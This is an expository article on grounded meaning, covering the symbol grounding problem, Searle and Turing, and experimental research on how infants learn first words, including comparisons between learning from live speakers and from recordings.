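# Human language acquisition and evolution as a benchmark for grounded meaning

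## What grounded meaning is and why human language is the standard example

Grounded meaning is the meaning a word has for its user through some connection to the world, not only through its relations to other words. A child who hears "spoon" and hands over a spoon has such a connection. The spoon is the word's referent, the thing, property or event that the word picks out. A dictionary relates "spoon" to "utensil" and "utensil" to "tool", but nothing in it connects any of these words to an actual spoon.

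Human language is the standard example of grounded meaning mainly because hardly anyone doubts that an adult speaker's words have it, whereas philosophers, linguists and AI researchers disagree about whether a monkey's alarm call, a robot's label or a chatbot's sentence does. Human language is also by far the largest case. A twenty-year-old native speaker of American English knows about 42,000 words, according to Xie and Alanwar's *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). No other species has built a stock of tens of thousands of signs that a community maintains across generations and combines by rule. Every speaker began with no words and learned them while seeing and touching things and dealing with other people. Researchers disagree about which parts of that history give words their meaning, and about whether a machine could, or must, acquire meaning in a similar way.

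### The symbol grounding problem

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the problem its usual form in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He criticized the theory that the mind is a symbol system, which is a set of tokens, such as marks on paper or states of a computer, and rules for combining them that depend only on the tokens' shapes. His 2003 encyclopedia entry of the same title uses arithmetic as an example. A desk calculator turns "1 + 1" into "2" by rules about numerals. People can read the result as a truth about quantities, but that interpretation takes place in their heads. Harnad asked how the interpretation of symbols could belong to the system that uses them, instead of being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

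Harnad gives the example of a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every string of characters she looks up leads only to more characters. Learning a second language this way would be difficult but conceivable, and cryptologists have done something close to it with ancient scripts because they already had a first language and knowledge of the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible to learn a first language this way, which is what a purely symbolic model of the mind would have to do. In a footnote he extended the claim from the dictionary to the entire body of Chinese literature.

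Harnad's solution is to connect some words to categories that the learner has acquired through the senses. When a learner sees a horse, their nervous system forms an analog copy of the pattern on the retina, which Harnad called an iconic representation. Comparing these copies is enough to tell two horses apart, but not to call them both "horse", because the copies vary endlessly and shade into those of mules and donkeys. Naming requires a categorical representation, a detector that keeps only the features separating horses from the things that resemble them. Some detectors may be innate, but most must come from experience. A learner who can recognise the categories named by "horse" and "stripes" can then learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes". The description grounds the new word in the simpler ones, so the learner could identify a zebra without having seen one before.

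Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, restricts the grounding problem to content words such as "cat", which have referents and make up at least 95 percent of the vocabulary. Function words such as "if" need no direct contact with the world. Harnad's *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* summarises research on the structure of dictionaries, which suggests that as few as 1,000 content words could be enough to define all the rest, and that these are among the words children learn earliest. If the estimate is right, only this small set has to be learned through the senses, and the other content words can be learned from definitions.

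Harnad now requires more of that start. In the 1990 paper he granted that movement was important but set it aside. In the more recent text he treats action as essential, saying that the learner must do things with horses and spoons, get some of them wrong and be corrected. For this reason he denies that language models trained on text have any grounding.

The philosopher John Searle had already rejected this kind of remedy. In his Chinese Room argument of 1980, he imagined himself answering questions in Chinese by following a program's rules, without knowing a word of the language. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) summarizes him as holding that adding cameras and microphones would change nothing, because they would supply "just more Chinese". Harnad replies that Searle can execute a program by hand, since a program is the same whatever runs it, but he cannot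 become a robot that sees and grasps that way, so he cannot testify that the robot lacks understanding. This reply blocks Searle's argument but gives no reason to think that the robot does understand. It also works only if sensing is part of the mechanism that is supposed to do the understanding. A camera plugged into a finished symbol program would not meet that condition, and Harnad had dismissed that arrangement in 1990.

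*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Searle's criticism also covers neural networks, while Harnad criticized only symbolic AI. Harnad saw neural networks as a likely part of the solution because they could learn which features identify a horse.

### Reference, correct use, understanding and consciousness

Saying that a word has meaning for a speaker can mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

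Having a referent is the least demanding requirement for grounded meaning. The words "Tony Blair" in an old newspaper refer to Tony Blair, though the newspaper understands nothing. The minds of writers and readers connect the printed name to the man. Harnad used the same name to show that a referent is not the same as a meaning, because "Tony Blair" and "Cheri Blair's husband" pick out the same man in different ways.

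A speaker can use a word correctly while knowing rather little. Xie and Alanwar recall the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of a person who cannot tell an elm from a beech but still uses "elm" correctly, because her community includes experts who can tell them apart. Searle's Chinese room thought experiment is a more extreme case, in which he gives correct answers in Chinese without understanding any of them.

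Understanding a word requires more of the speaker herself. Harnad's test for grounding is whether she can pick out the word's referent. Putnam's speaker knows that an elm is a tree but could not find one in a wood, so by that test she only partly understands "elm". The philosopher David Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, describes a being without senses that talks knowledgeably about red and relies on other people's mastery of the word. He calls this partial understanding. Understanding therefore comes in degrees, and speakers rely on one another's knowledge to make up for what they lack.

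A robot might live among people for a lifetime and pick out every referent correctly without being conscious of anything. For this reason, Harnad held that grounding is necessary for meaning but perhaps not sufficient. He thinks that real understanding involves feeling as well as practical ability. Searle's argument also relies on what understanding feels like, since he knows from his own experience that he does not understand Chinese. Studies of children cannot settle much here, because an experimenter can establish that an infant looks at the ball on hearing "ball" but has no comparable way to find out what hearing the word is like for the infant.

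Even on the practical side, a single success is easy to overrate. A robot that obeys "Pick up the red mug" may have learned the whole phrase as a unit or be following an incidental cue. Quigley and Maynard (2025), in *A framework for auditing grounding claims*, tested an agent in a simulated grid world. It interpreted individual symbols accurately but failed on a combination withheld from it, even though combining its own interpretations by the stated rule would have given the right answer. They also distinguish what a mechanism contributes to success now from whether it was retained because of that contribution. In their tests, they found evidence of a present contribution but could not certify that the mechanism was retained because of it.

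### Turing's child machine

Four decades before Harnad's paper, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed giving a machine something like a childhood. He wanted a machine that could pass for a human in written conversation, and he estimated that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might write the program by hand. As a quicker method, he suggested programming the mind of a child and then educating it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The experimenter would teach one such machine, see how well it learned, then alter it and try again. Turing likened this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a mutation to correct it.

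Near the end of the paper, he suggested starting either with an abstract activity such as chess or by giving the machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teaching it English as a child is normally taught: "Things would be pointed out and named, etc." He did not know which was right and recommended trying both.

This is an early statement of the developmental route to language, but Turing proposed it to save labour, not to cure meaningless symbols. Elsewhere in the same discussion, he was not much concerned that the machine would have no legs and might have no eyes, because the education of Helen Keller, the deafblind American author, had shown that teaching can succeed if teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. Rewards and punishments alone would convey too little, since the amount of information they carry cannot exceed the number given. Turing therefore treated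 a responsive partner as indispensable, whereas Harnad requires sensory and practical contact with things. Keller's case cannot decide between them because, as Chalmers notes, she had touch, taste and smell, and she was not born deaf or blind.

Beuls and Van Eecke (2024), in *Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions. What about Machines?*, propose artificial agents that acquire language by taking part in situated communicative interactions. *Lexical Consensus* (2026) tests whether agents can learn a usable vocabulary through grounded instruction, and takes up a proposal that acquiring language is a more informative test of AI than imitating behaviour.

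### Three uses of human acquisition as a benchmark

Writers cite children in this debate for three purposes. The most modest is to prove that a learner can acquire grounded meaning at all. Every generation of infants does so, although Harnad's dictionary example makes it seem impossible to start. That proof is secure, but infants have eyes, hands, talkative adults around them and a brain with a long evolutionary past, and their success does not show which of these a learner could do without.

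Some writers use the child's situation more boldly, as a list of conditions that any speaker must meet. Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, follows the psycholinguist Herbert Clark in listing what a child must have: a space shared with the speaker, shared attention, speech as the primary medium, and agreement on how words refer. The psychologists Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy, whom Chalmers quotes, go further, holding that word meaning "in both human and AI systems must be grounded in perception and action".

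Inferring how anything must learn from how humans learn requires a separate argument. Clark's list needs amending even for humans, since children who sign acquire language without speech, as Kennington acknowledges. Chalmers distinguishes the claim that humans cannot think without ever having had senses from the claim that no possible being could. Aquinas accepted the first but rejected the second, because he believed that angels think without sensing. Chalmers also rejects the second. He imagines a being whose only contact with the world is language, and argues that it could refer to Barack Obama through a community whose talk of Obama traces back to the man himself.

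The argument assumes that such a being is conceivable and that nothing known about thinking rules it out, which a determined opponent can reject. The being also depends on people who can see for its referents. Chalmers has a good case against requiring every individual speaker to have senses, but his example does not address whether a whole community could do without them.

The remaining use treats the child as a measure of how much can be learned from how little data. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), children are exposed to 2 to 7 million words a year and fewer than 100 million by the age of 13. Language models typically train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. The challenge limited entrants to 10 million or 100 million words of text, about 40 percent of it written for children or suited to them. The best entries outperformed Llama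 2, a model trained on trillions of words. The tests covered grammar and other tasks within language, so a system could win without connecting the word "cat" to actual cats.

These uses call for different evidence, as the example of sight shows. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) notes that vision is not necessary for acquiring language, since blind children do so largely without difficulty, but it also cites research linking visual grounding to faster learning. Sight may therefore help explain why children learn language efficiently without being a necessary condition for learning it.

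The gap in data does not identify a condition by itself either. *Baby Scale* (2026) attributes the gap to several likely causes, including the models' design, training method and training data. One hypothesis is that caregivers' speech, which moves from simple utterances to complex conversation, is unusually good teaching material. *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (2024) tested this on language models and found no unique benefit from the ordering. That points towards something else in how children learn, perhaps their interaction with the people talking to them, but the experiment did not isolate it.

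Whether a learner's words are connected to the world doesn't depend on how many words it needs to learn from. A machine that needed ten thousand times as many words as a child could still acquire grounded meaning, and the proof that children acquire it would stand even if each child needed a billion words.

### The cases

Five ingredients matter most in the debate over grounded meaning: perception, action, a responsive partner, input from an existing language, and an evolved history. Perception and action put a learner in contact with the things that words name. A responsive partner adjusts to what the learner does. Input from an existing language consists of words that other people already use with meaning. An evolved history matters above all to teleosemantics, the theory that a sign's meaning depends on the function for which selection favoured the sign or the mechanism that produces it.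 Finding out what each ingredient contributes requires studying learners and signallers that lack some of them.

| Case | Perception | Action | Responsive partner | Input from an existing language | Evolved history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted, hearing infants | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Infants taught by a recorded video | Yes | Not on the things shown | No | Yes | Yes |
| Blind children | All senses except sight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
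| Deaf children with a sign language | All senses except hearing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deaf children who created a language in Nicaragua | All senses except hearing | Yes | Yes, one another | Very little for the first group; later arrivals learned from earlier ones | Yes |
| Monkeys giving alarm calls | Yes | Yes | Partly: listeners react | No | Yes |
| Robots and software agents that interact | Through sensors or a simulation | Yes | Yes | In some experiments | No biological history |
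| Networks trained on children's recordings | Recorded images only | No | No | Yes | No |
| Text-only language models | No | No | Not while learning from text | Yes | No |
| An imagined duplicate of a speaker, with no past | Yes, once it exists | Yes, once it exists | Only from then on | None before its first words | No |

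## How sighted, hearing infants learn their first words

Sighted, hearing infants have all five ingredients, but they still have to work out what a word refers to. In 1960 the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined an anthropologist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a field. *Rapid Word Learning Under Uncertainty via Cross-Situational Statistics* (Yu and Smith, 2007) lists some possible meanings: a rabbit, the grass, the field and the rabbit's ears. Pointing at the rabbit again would not help much, because its ears would still be in view. The learner also has to find the limits of the category. An infant who connects "dog" with the family's terrier must still learn that the word includes chihuahuas but not cows.

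Learners' biases narrow the possible meanings of a new word. According to *Propose but verify* (Trueswell, Medina and colleagues, 2013), toddlers and adults tend to assume that a new word names a whole object rather than a part of it, and that it applies to other things of the same shape rather than the same size or colour. These biases favour the rabbit over its ears. They don't help an infant who can see a cup, a spoon and a dog decide which one a parent is talking about, and they are of little use for learning "milk", a substance, or "nose", a body part.

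### Word comprehension at six to nine months

Researchers long believed that infants spent most of their first year learning the sounds of their language and began to learn meanings at 9 to 15 months. By then, infants can use the situation and a speaker's behaviour to infer what the speaker is trying to communicate, an ability called intention reading. Bergelson and Swingley (2012), in *At 6–9 months, human infants know the meanings of many common nouns*, tested 33 younger infants on words for foods and body parts that they might have learned at home.

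Each infant sat on a parent's lap in front of a screen while a camera tracked the infant's eyes. The parent heard sentences such as "Where's the banana?" through headphones and repeated them, so the infant heard a familiar voice. The parent also wore a visor that hid the screen, which prevented them from hinting at the answer. In 32 trials the screen showed one food and one body part, such as a banana and some hair. In another 16 it showed a single scene, such as a table with four foods on it.

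An infant might look at a banana just because bananas are attractive. To correct for this, Bergelson and Swingley compared how much infants looked at the banana on hearing "banana" with how much they looked at it on hearing "hair". The word made an average difference of 7.4 percentage points, and 26 of the 33 infants looked more at the named picture by this measure. The effect in the scenes was smaller, at 4.2 points, and less consistent across words. The six- and seven-month-olds did better than chance on both tasks even when analysed separately. Their parents had mostly not noticed. Half of those who filled in a checklist of 395 words said their child understood fewer than eight of them.

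The effects are small, and the experiment cannot establish which words any one infant knew. But the infants applied the words to photographs they had never seen, so they had learned more than a link between a sound and one object in their kitchen. The experiment does not show whether they could already read intentions to some extent at six months or could learn words without doing so.

Bergelson and Swingley (2015), in *Early word comprehension in infants*, obtained the same result with video clips and a new set of words. Another study, *Word knowledge in six- to nine-month-old Norwegian infants?*, found it only when the infants had additional cues from word frequency, so success at this age may depend a good deal on the test.

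It is less clear how comprehension grows after that. Bergelson and Swingley's 2012 experiment also included 50 older children, and performance hardly changed until about 14 months, when it improved sharply. Only seven of those children were between 14 and 16 months old, though the 2015 experiment also found a large improvement around that age. *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood* (Frank et al., 2026) combined data from many studies and found continuous improvement from infancy to age five. Children recognized words faster, more accurately and more consistently as they got older, and these gains were closely related to vocabulary size. The two findings are compatible, because continuous growth can still speed up in the second year.

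### Cross-situational learning

An infant who cannot tell what a word means on one occasion could work it out by tracking which things are present each time they hear it. This is called cross-situational learning. Smith and Yu (2008) give an example in *Infants rapidly learn word-referent mappings via cross-situational statistics*. An infant hears "bat" and "ball" while looking at a bat and a ball, and cannot tell which word names which thing. Later the infant hears "ball" and "dog" while looking at a ball and a dog. "Ball" has now occurred twice with a ball and only once with each of the other two things, but "bat" has occurred equally often with the bat and the ball. After a third scene, with "dog" and "bat", each word has occurred twice with the thing it names and once with each of the others.

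| Word heard | Times with a bat in view | Times with a ball in view | Times with a dog in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bat" | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| "ball" | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| "dog" | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each word has occurred with its referent every time and with each wrong candidate half the time. The infant could now match all three words correctly, even though every scene was ambiguous.

Yu and Smith tested whether people can do this on a larger scale. They asked 38 students to learn 18 invented words for unusual objects, such as a facial sauna. Each trial presented two words and two pictures in the easiest condition, and four of each in the hardest, which allows 16 possible pairings. The students met each word six times in under six minutes of training, then chose its picture from four. They got more than 16 of the 18 words right in the easiest condition and almost 10 in the hardest. Guessing would have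 produced four or five. Before the test, many had said they were sure they knew none of the words.

A second experiment used only the hardest format and varied the size of the vocabulary. Students learned about nine and a half words out of 18, and about five out of nine, so doubling the vocabulary left the proportion learned roughly unchanged. With more objects in the set, any particular wrong object appears less often alongside a given word, which makes the right one easier to identify.

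Smith and Yu then tried a simpler version with 55 infants aged 12 and 14 months. The infants saw 30 slides in less than four minutes, each with two brightly coloured shapes and two invented words such as "manu" and "bosa". When they later heard one word and saw two shapes, 46 of the 55 looked longer on average at the correct shape. At each age, the infants as a group reliably learned four of the six words.

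These results show that infants can combine evidence from several ambiguous scenes. But the scenes were extremely simple, and a word never occurred without its referent. At home, parents also mention things that are absent, as when a parent says "Let's go to the zoo" in the kitchen.

### Keeping one guess and testing it

Medina, Snedeker and colleagues (2011), in *How words can and cannot be learned by observation*, doubted that the method would work in such conditions. They muted 288 forty-second videos of parents talking to infants of 12 to 15 months and inserted a beep where the parent had said a particular common noun or verb. Adults watched the videos and guessed the missing word. At least half of the viewers guessed correctly for only 7 percent of the videos, and fewer than a third did so for 90 percent. In the 7 percent, the missing word was always a noun for a whole object, such as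 "ball" or "horse".

In a second experiment, Medina and colleagues replaced the beeps with invented words, so that viewers could follow the same word through five videos, and varied when a clear video appeared. When it came first, 37 percent of final guesses were right, compared with about 10 percent when it came third or last. A learner who stored and compared all the evidence should do equally well in any order. Viewers who saw only unclear videos did not improve from one video to the next. When viewers had a break of one to three days before a clear final video, 47 percent of their guesses about it were right, compared with 22 percent without the break, presumably because they had forgotten their earlier wrong guesses.

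Trueswell and colleagues call the strategy behind this pattern "propose but verify". The learner guesses one meaning on first hearing a word and remembers only that guess. If it fits the next time the learner hears the word, the learner keeps it with more confidence. If it doesn't, the learner drops it and guesses again from whatever is present.

Trueswell and colleagues tested the idea on simple pictures like those Yu and Smith had used. Fifteen students heard 12 invented words five times each, and each time they clicked on one of five pictures. If "zud" meant bear and a student first clicked on a door, the next display for "zud" would include another bear, and a student who had kept track of all five pictures would favour it. But after a wrong guess, students chose correctly only one time in five, the rate expected by chance, and they looked at the correct picture no more than at any other.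 They reached the same conclusion in two further experiments in which some displays contained only two pictures, leaving a single alternative to remember.

Propose but verify can also explain why Yu and Smith's students succeeded. A learner who drops each guess when it fails a test will soon discard the wrong ones and keep the correct ones, so scores rise without any counting. Yu and Smith measured only the final scores, which either strategy could produce. Smith and Yu acknowledged that their infant results could also be explained either way.

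The adults in these experiments already had a language and had to answer each time, which might encourage them to remember one guess and forget the rest. Medina and colleagues tested the effect of answering by letting some participants watch the first half without responding, and it made no difference. It remains uncertain whether one-year-olds learn in the same way. Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, still describe the evidence on whether learners track several meanings at once as mixed. The dispute is about memory, and on either account an infant needs some occasions when the word and its referent occur together. How common and how clear those occasions are matters a great deal.

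### What the infant sees

Medina and colleagues filmed their videos from across the room. Trueswell and colleagues concede that someone watching such a video may not notice what the child noticed. An infant holding a toy close to the face sees little else, while the camera also records the sofa and everything on the floor. Caplan et al. (2023) report that adults learn words better from video of a play session shot from the child's viewpoint than from an observer's video of the same session.

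Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The infant's view redefines the problem of referential uncertainty in early word learning*, therefore measured the uncertainty from the infant's side, using head-mounted eye trackers while parents and infants played with toys. If only the objects an infant attends to count as candidate meanings, the infant has far fewer to choose from than Quine's anthropologist. *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning* (2025) supports this, since infants attend to only a few objects in a scene, but adds that they may attach a word to the wrong object when the most eye-catching one is not the one the parent is naming. They would then need to hear the word on other occasions to correct the mistake, so a narrow view makes cross-situational learning easier, but infants still need it.

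Clerkin, Hart and colleagues (2017), in *Real-world visual statistics and infants' first-learned object names*, analysed head-camera images from 147 family meals with infants of about nine months. The scenes were highly cluttered, but a very small set of objects was present almost all the time, while most others appeared rarely. Infants who get to know those few objects well have fewer possible referents to consider when learning their first words.

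Infants also influence what they see. In *Baby Geniuses* (2026), Oppenheimer's profile of Chen Yu, Yu recalls recording his own children and realizing that they could not see the things he was pointing at. The profile also describes a study of parents and toddlers reading picture books, in which a toddler's own pointing reduced uncertainty about a word more than the parent's pointing did. Toddlers learned words more efficiently when they led. This is evidence that action helps children learn their first words, but here it helps because a parent notices the pointing and names the picture. It therefore works through joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing and each is aware that the other is doing so.

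### How often speech is about something in view

Play sessions and picture books are favourable occasions for learning words. To study ordinary days, researchers use egocentric video, which is recorded from the learner's viewpoint, usually by a head-mounted camera. They can then measure referential alignment, the degree to which an utterance is about something the learner can see at that moment.

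In *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience using multimodal language models*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 325 hours of such recordings from the homes of 19 English-speaking American children aged 5 to 36 months. Judging every utterance by hand would have taken too long, so they used CLIP, a neural network trained to match images with their captions, to score how well each utterance fitted what the camera was recording. To check the scores, they asked 80 people to match utterances with video frames. People succeeded more often where CLIP's scores were higher.

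About 13 percent of what adults said was highly aligned with the child's view, though the figure was around 16 percent in some families and 8 percent in others. Much of the rest was about things that weren't there, such as "when we go back to Ohio, you'll see lots of cows", or was conversation between adults. Utterances with concrete words were better aligned than those with abstract ones. The method can score alignment too high or too low. It gave a fairly high score to a question about a fork in a kitchen where no fork was visible, and it would miss a parent naming a ball two seconds before the child turned to look at it.

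Frank and colleagues used a different network on a larger set of recordings, 2,441 hours from 48 children, and it classed 10 percent of utterances as aligned. Comparison with human judgments suggested that the true figure was nearer 16 percent. These percentages are not comparable with the 7 percent that Medina and colleagues found, because an utterance can be about something in view even when people can't guess the word from a silent video.

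Even if only a small share of utterances is aligned, the yearly total can be large. Frank and colleagues count about 700 utterances an hour in their recordings, including the child's own, and assume 4,000 waking hours a year. At 10 percent, that makes about 280,000 aligned utterances a year.

There are also reasons to think that infants do most of their early word learning in these moments. An utterance about Ohio only adds false pairings to a table of counts, linking its words to whatever is in the room. A learner who keeps a single guess gains even more from a clear occasion, as long as it comes before the learner has settled on a wrong guess. Frank and colleagues cite research in which children whose parents' speech was better aligned tended to learn words faster. The neural networks they trained on the recordings also learned more from the aligned tenth than from the whole. The evidence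 from children is correlational, and parents who often name what their child is looking at may differ from other parents in other helpful ways.

### Verbs, abstract words and sentence structure

None of this works nearly as well for verbs. When one dog chases another, the second flees and both run, so the scene fits all three verbs. Parents also often name an action before or after it happens, as in "Shall we put your shoes on?" Verbs such as "know" are harder still, because knowing can't be seen. Gleitman, Cassidy and colleagues (2005) argue in *Hard Words* that children's main difficulty with such words is discovering which word expresses the idea, rather than grasping the idea itself.

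Seeing more scenes may even make a verb harder to learn. Medina and colleagues point out that someone is nearly always looking at something and there is always some "thing" in view. A learner who searches for what all the occasions of a verb have in common will drift towards similarly vague meanings. *Seeking Meaning* (2025) lists laboratory experiments in which people learned verbs and adjectives by comparing situations, so the method can work for these words in principle, and the difficulty lies in the scenes that children actually encounter.

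The psychologist Lila Gleitman, a co-author of *Hard Words*, proposed that children use the structure of the sentence around a new word to narrow down its meaning, a process called syntactic bootstrapping. *How Early is Infants' Attention to Objects and Actions Shaped by Culture?* describes experiments in which two-year-olds watched events such as a girl petting a toy dog. Some heard "The girl is petting the blick" and others heard "The girl is blicking the dog". The children then saw two new scenes, the girl petting a pillow and the girl kissing the dog, and had to point to the one that matched the new word. Children at this age tend to connect a new noun with the object and a new verb with the action, even though they have watched the same event.

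The structure of a sentence can help infants tell nouns from verbs, and it can also help them work out what a verb means. A verb with a subject and an object, as in "The girl is blicking the dog", probably describes something that one participant does to another. A verb followed by a whole clause, as in "Mummy gorps that the dog is hungry", probably concerns thinking or speaking, which watching Mummy would not reveal. Both inferences use distributional information, which is what can be learned about a word from the other words it occurs with.

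An infant cannot begin this way. Trueswell and colleagues note that a complete novice has to rely on observation, because sentence structure is informative only to someone who already knows something about the language. On this account, children learn concrete nouns first, and a child who knows "girl" and "dog" can use them to make sense of the sentences in which new verbs appear. A sentence frame is also less specific than a description such as Harnad's "a horse with stripes", because it indicates only the type of meaning to look for. "Knows", "thinks" and "says" all fit the sentence about Mummy and the hungry dog, so the child still has to work out which of them "gorps" means from the occasion and from what people say next.

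## Infants who learn from a live person and infants who learn from a screen

Parents talk about what an infant sees, but they also use the infant's name, wait for an answer and notice which toy the infant has picked up. A recording can contain the same words and toys, but it doesn't respond to what the infant does. Comparing live with recorded speech is therefore one way to find out what a responsive partner adds.

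### The Mandarin experiment

Young infants can hear differences between the speech sounds of any language, but between 6 and 12 months they lose much of this ability for contrasts that their own language doesn't use. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-language experience in infancy*, investigated what kind of experience would reverse the loss. They recruited 32 American infants, aged just over nine months, from English-only homes and randomly assigned half to hear Mandarin and half to hear English. The infants attended 12 laboratory sessions of 25 minutes each over four weeks. Four native speakers took turns reading children's books and playing with toys. Up to three infants at a time sat on a blanket about three feet from the speaker, who made eye contact with them and used their names.

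The test used two Mandarin consonants that sound roughly like "ch" and "sh" to an English speaker. Kuhl and colleagues synthesized two syllables that differed only in how quickly the consonant reached its full loudness. One syllable played repeatedly, and the infants learned that a mechanical toy, such as a drumming bear, started whenever that syllable changed to the other. An infant who heard the change would turn towards the toy before it started. Not turning when the syllable stayed the same also counted as correct, so guessing would produce a score of 50 percent.

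The infants who had heard Mandarin scored 65.7 percent and those who had heard English scored 56.7 percent. After five hours of Mandarin, the first group did about as well as infants in Taiwan who had heard it all their lives. The two American groups did equally well on the English contrast between "r" and "l", so the Mandarin group wasn't simply better at the task. The infants were tested 2 to 12 days after the last session, and those tested later did no worse.

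In a second experiment, another 32 infants of the same age had the same number of sessions with DVDs of the same speakers, books and toys. Half saw and heard the speakers, and half only heard them. The camera had filmed from the infant's position, so the speaker seemed to be looking at the child. Neither group did better than the infants who had heard only English. Both did worse than the live Mandarin group, even though they had heard more Mandarin, about 50,000 syllables on average compared with 33,000.

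These results are about speech sounds, not word meaning. An infant can tell two syllables apart without knowing that either belongs to a word, let alone what the word means. Researchers in other fields sometimes leave this out, as the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller did when they cited the finding to argue that a language model cannot learn meaning from text alone. The groups were also small, and only ten infants completed both the live Mandarin sessions and the test. Live and recorded speech were tested in separate experiments, so infants were not randomly assigned to a person or a screen.

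Differences in attention could also explain why infants learned more from a live person. Observers rated the infants' attention at 3.5 out of 5 in the live Mandarin sessions, 2.8 with video and 1.5 with sound alone. But the infants who watched video learned no more than those who only heard the sound, even though they paid much more attention.

Kuhl and colleagues suggested that a live person helps infants learn by attracting their attention and motivating them, and also by showing them what the person is talking about. The speakers often looked at the toy they were naming, and the infants followed their gaze, which may have helped the infants pick out words from speech. Only the second kind of help would contribute directly to grounded meaning, because it connects a word to a thing, while attention and motivation would help an infant learn anything.

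UConn Today's *Infants Are More Likely to Learn When With a Peer* (2018) describes an experiment by Kuhl and others in which 31 nine-month-olds touched a screen to start videos of a Mandarin speaker, either alone or beside another infant. Recordings of brain activity showed more mature processing of the speech sounds in the infants who had company, and the effect was greater the more often they were given a new partner. The amount of video they watched did not explain the difference. Another nine-month-old cannot explain what the speaker is talking about, so company seems to help partly by making infants more alert.

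*Mother–infant social and language interactions at 3 months* (Endevelt-Shapira, Bosseler and colleagues, 2024) describes live interaction in the second half of the first year as "necessary to learn new phonetic units and words". That is too strong a conclusion to draw from one set of recordings that failed to teach infants. Kuhl and colleagues themselves noted that infants can learn sound categories from recordings of a few artificial syllables. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* cites experiments in which infants recovered their sensitivity to faces of another race by watching videos, and to foreign musical rhythms by listening to a CD.

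Adults seem to depend less than infants on a live teacher. In *Social Interaction Affects Neural Outcomes of Sign Language Learning*, Yusa, Kim and colleagues (2017) taught Japanese Sign Language to 46 hearing adults in ten 80-minute classes, either in person with a deaf signer or through DVDs of the signer's classes. The two groups performed equally well, but only those taught in person showed increased activity in a brain region involved in processing syntax.

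### Intention reading and pattern finding

In an influential account of what children gain from a partner, the psychologist Michael Tomasello attributes language learning to two sets of skills, intention reading and pattern finding. Intention reading includes sharing attention, following and directing it with gestures such as pointing, and recognizing what someone is trying to communicate. Pattern finding means noticing what different experiences have in common and generalizing from it.

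Beuls and Van Eecke illustrate how the two work together. A child's stuffed bear disappears and a caregiver says "bear gone". The child guesses that the whole utterance is about the bear's disappearance, without knowing that it contains two words. Later a ball rolls out of sight and the caregiver says "ball gone". By comparing the two occasions, the child can work out that "bear" goes with the bear, "ball" goes with the ball, and "gone" follows the name of whatever has disappeared. When the caregiver later says "gimme bear" with an outstretched hand, the child can use the familiar word "bear" to interpret the rest.

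A child's first guess at what an expression means can be wrong. Beuls and Van Eecke describe a Flemish two-year-old who had heard adults say "goed weekend" ("have a good weekend") when they left the day-care centre. At home, the child said it when leaving the room for a few minutes to fetch a toy. The child understood that people say it when they part, but not that it refers to Saturday and Sunday. On this account, children correct such mistakes by using an expression on many occasions and finding out whether it works.

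Cross-situational learning needs only a record of which words and things occur together. Intention reading also requires the child to treat an utterance as something a person is doing for a purpose, so joint attention matters a great deal. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* (Terrace, Bigelow and Beebe, 2022) distinguishes joint attention from two individuals merely looking at the same thing, which chimpanzees also do. An infant shows joint attention when she points at a dog and then looks round at her father. This ability usually appears between 9 and 12 months. Tomasello regards it as the result of a cognitive revolution at about nine months, whereas Terrace and colleagues hold that it grows out of the looks and sounds that infants exchange with their caregivers from birth.

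When parents name what a child is already looking at, the child can learn the right name either by linking the word to what she sees or by checking what the speaker is looking at, so it is hard to tell which she is doing. The psychologist Dare Baldwin separated the two in *Infants' ability to consult the speaker for clues to word reference* (1993), in which 48 infants aged 14 to 19 months heard new names, such as "peri", for new toys. Sometimes the experimenter looked at and named the toy the infant was already looking at. At other times she waited until the infant was absorbed in one toy, then looked at and named a different one. In that case, an infant who links a word to whatever she is looking at would learn the wrong name.

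Only infants of 18 to 19 months attached the word to the toy the experimenter was looking at. Those of 14 to 15 months didn't reliably learn the name even when she named the toy they were attending to. In an earlier experiment by Baldwin, infants of 16 to 19 months showed no tendency to attach the name to the wrong toy. Infants thus seem to realize first that a speaker may be naming something other than what they are looking at, and slightly later become able to use her gaze reliably to find out what it is.

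This is good evidence that toddlers use a speaker's attention to work out what a word names, but the ability appears rather late. Bergelson and Swingley's infants understood some common nouns at six months, about a year before Baldwin's infants succeeded in the harder condition. Either infants learn their first words without much intention reading, or they rely on a simpler form of it that works only when the adult follows their attention.

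Infants can follow someone's gaze to a toy without a responsive partner. In *The use of social and salience cues in early word learning*, Houston-Price, Plunkett and Duffy showed 15-month-olds a recorded face that turned towards one of two pictures, and the infants linked a new word to that picture. They also learned when a picture merely moved. The face may therefore have just drawn their eyes to one side of the screen, as the moving picture did, without the infants taking the person to mean anything.

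### Presence and responsiveness

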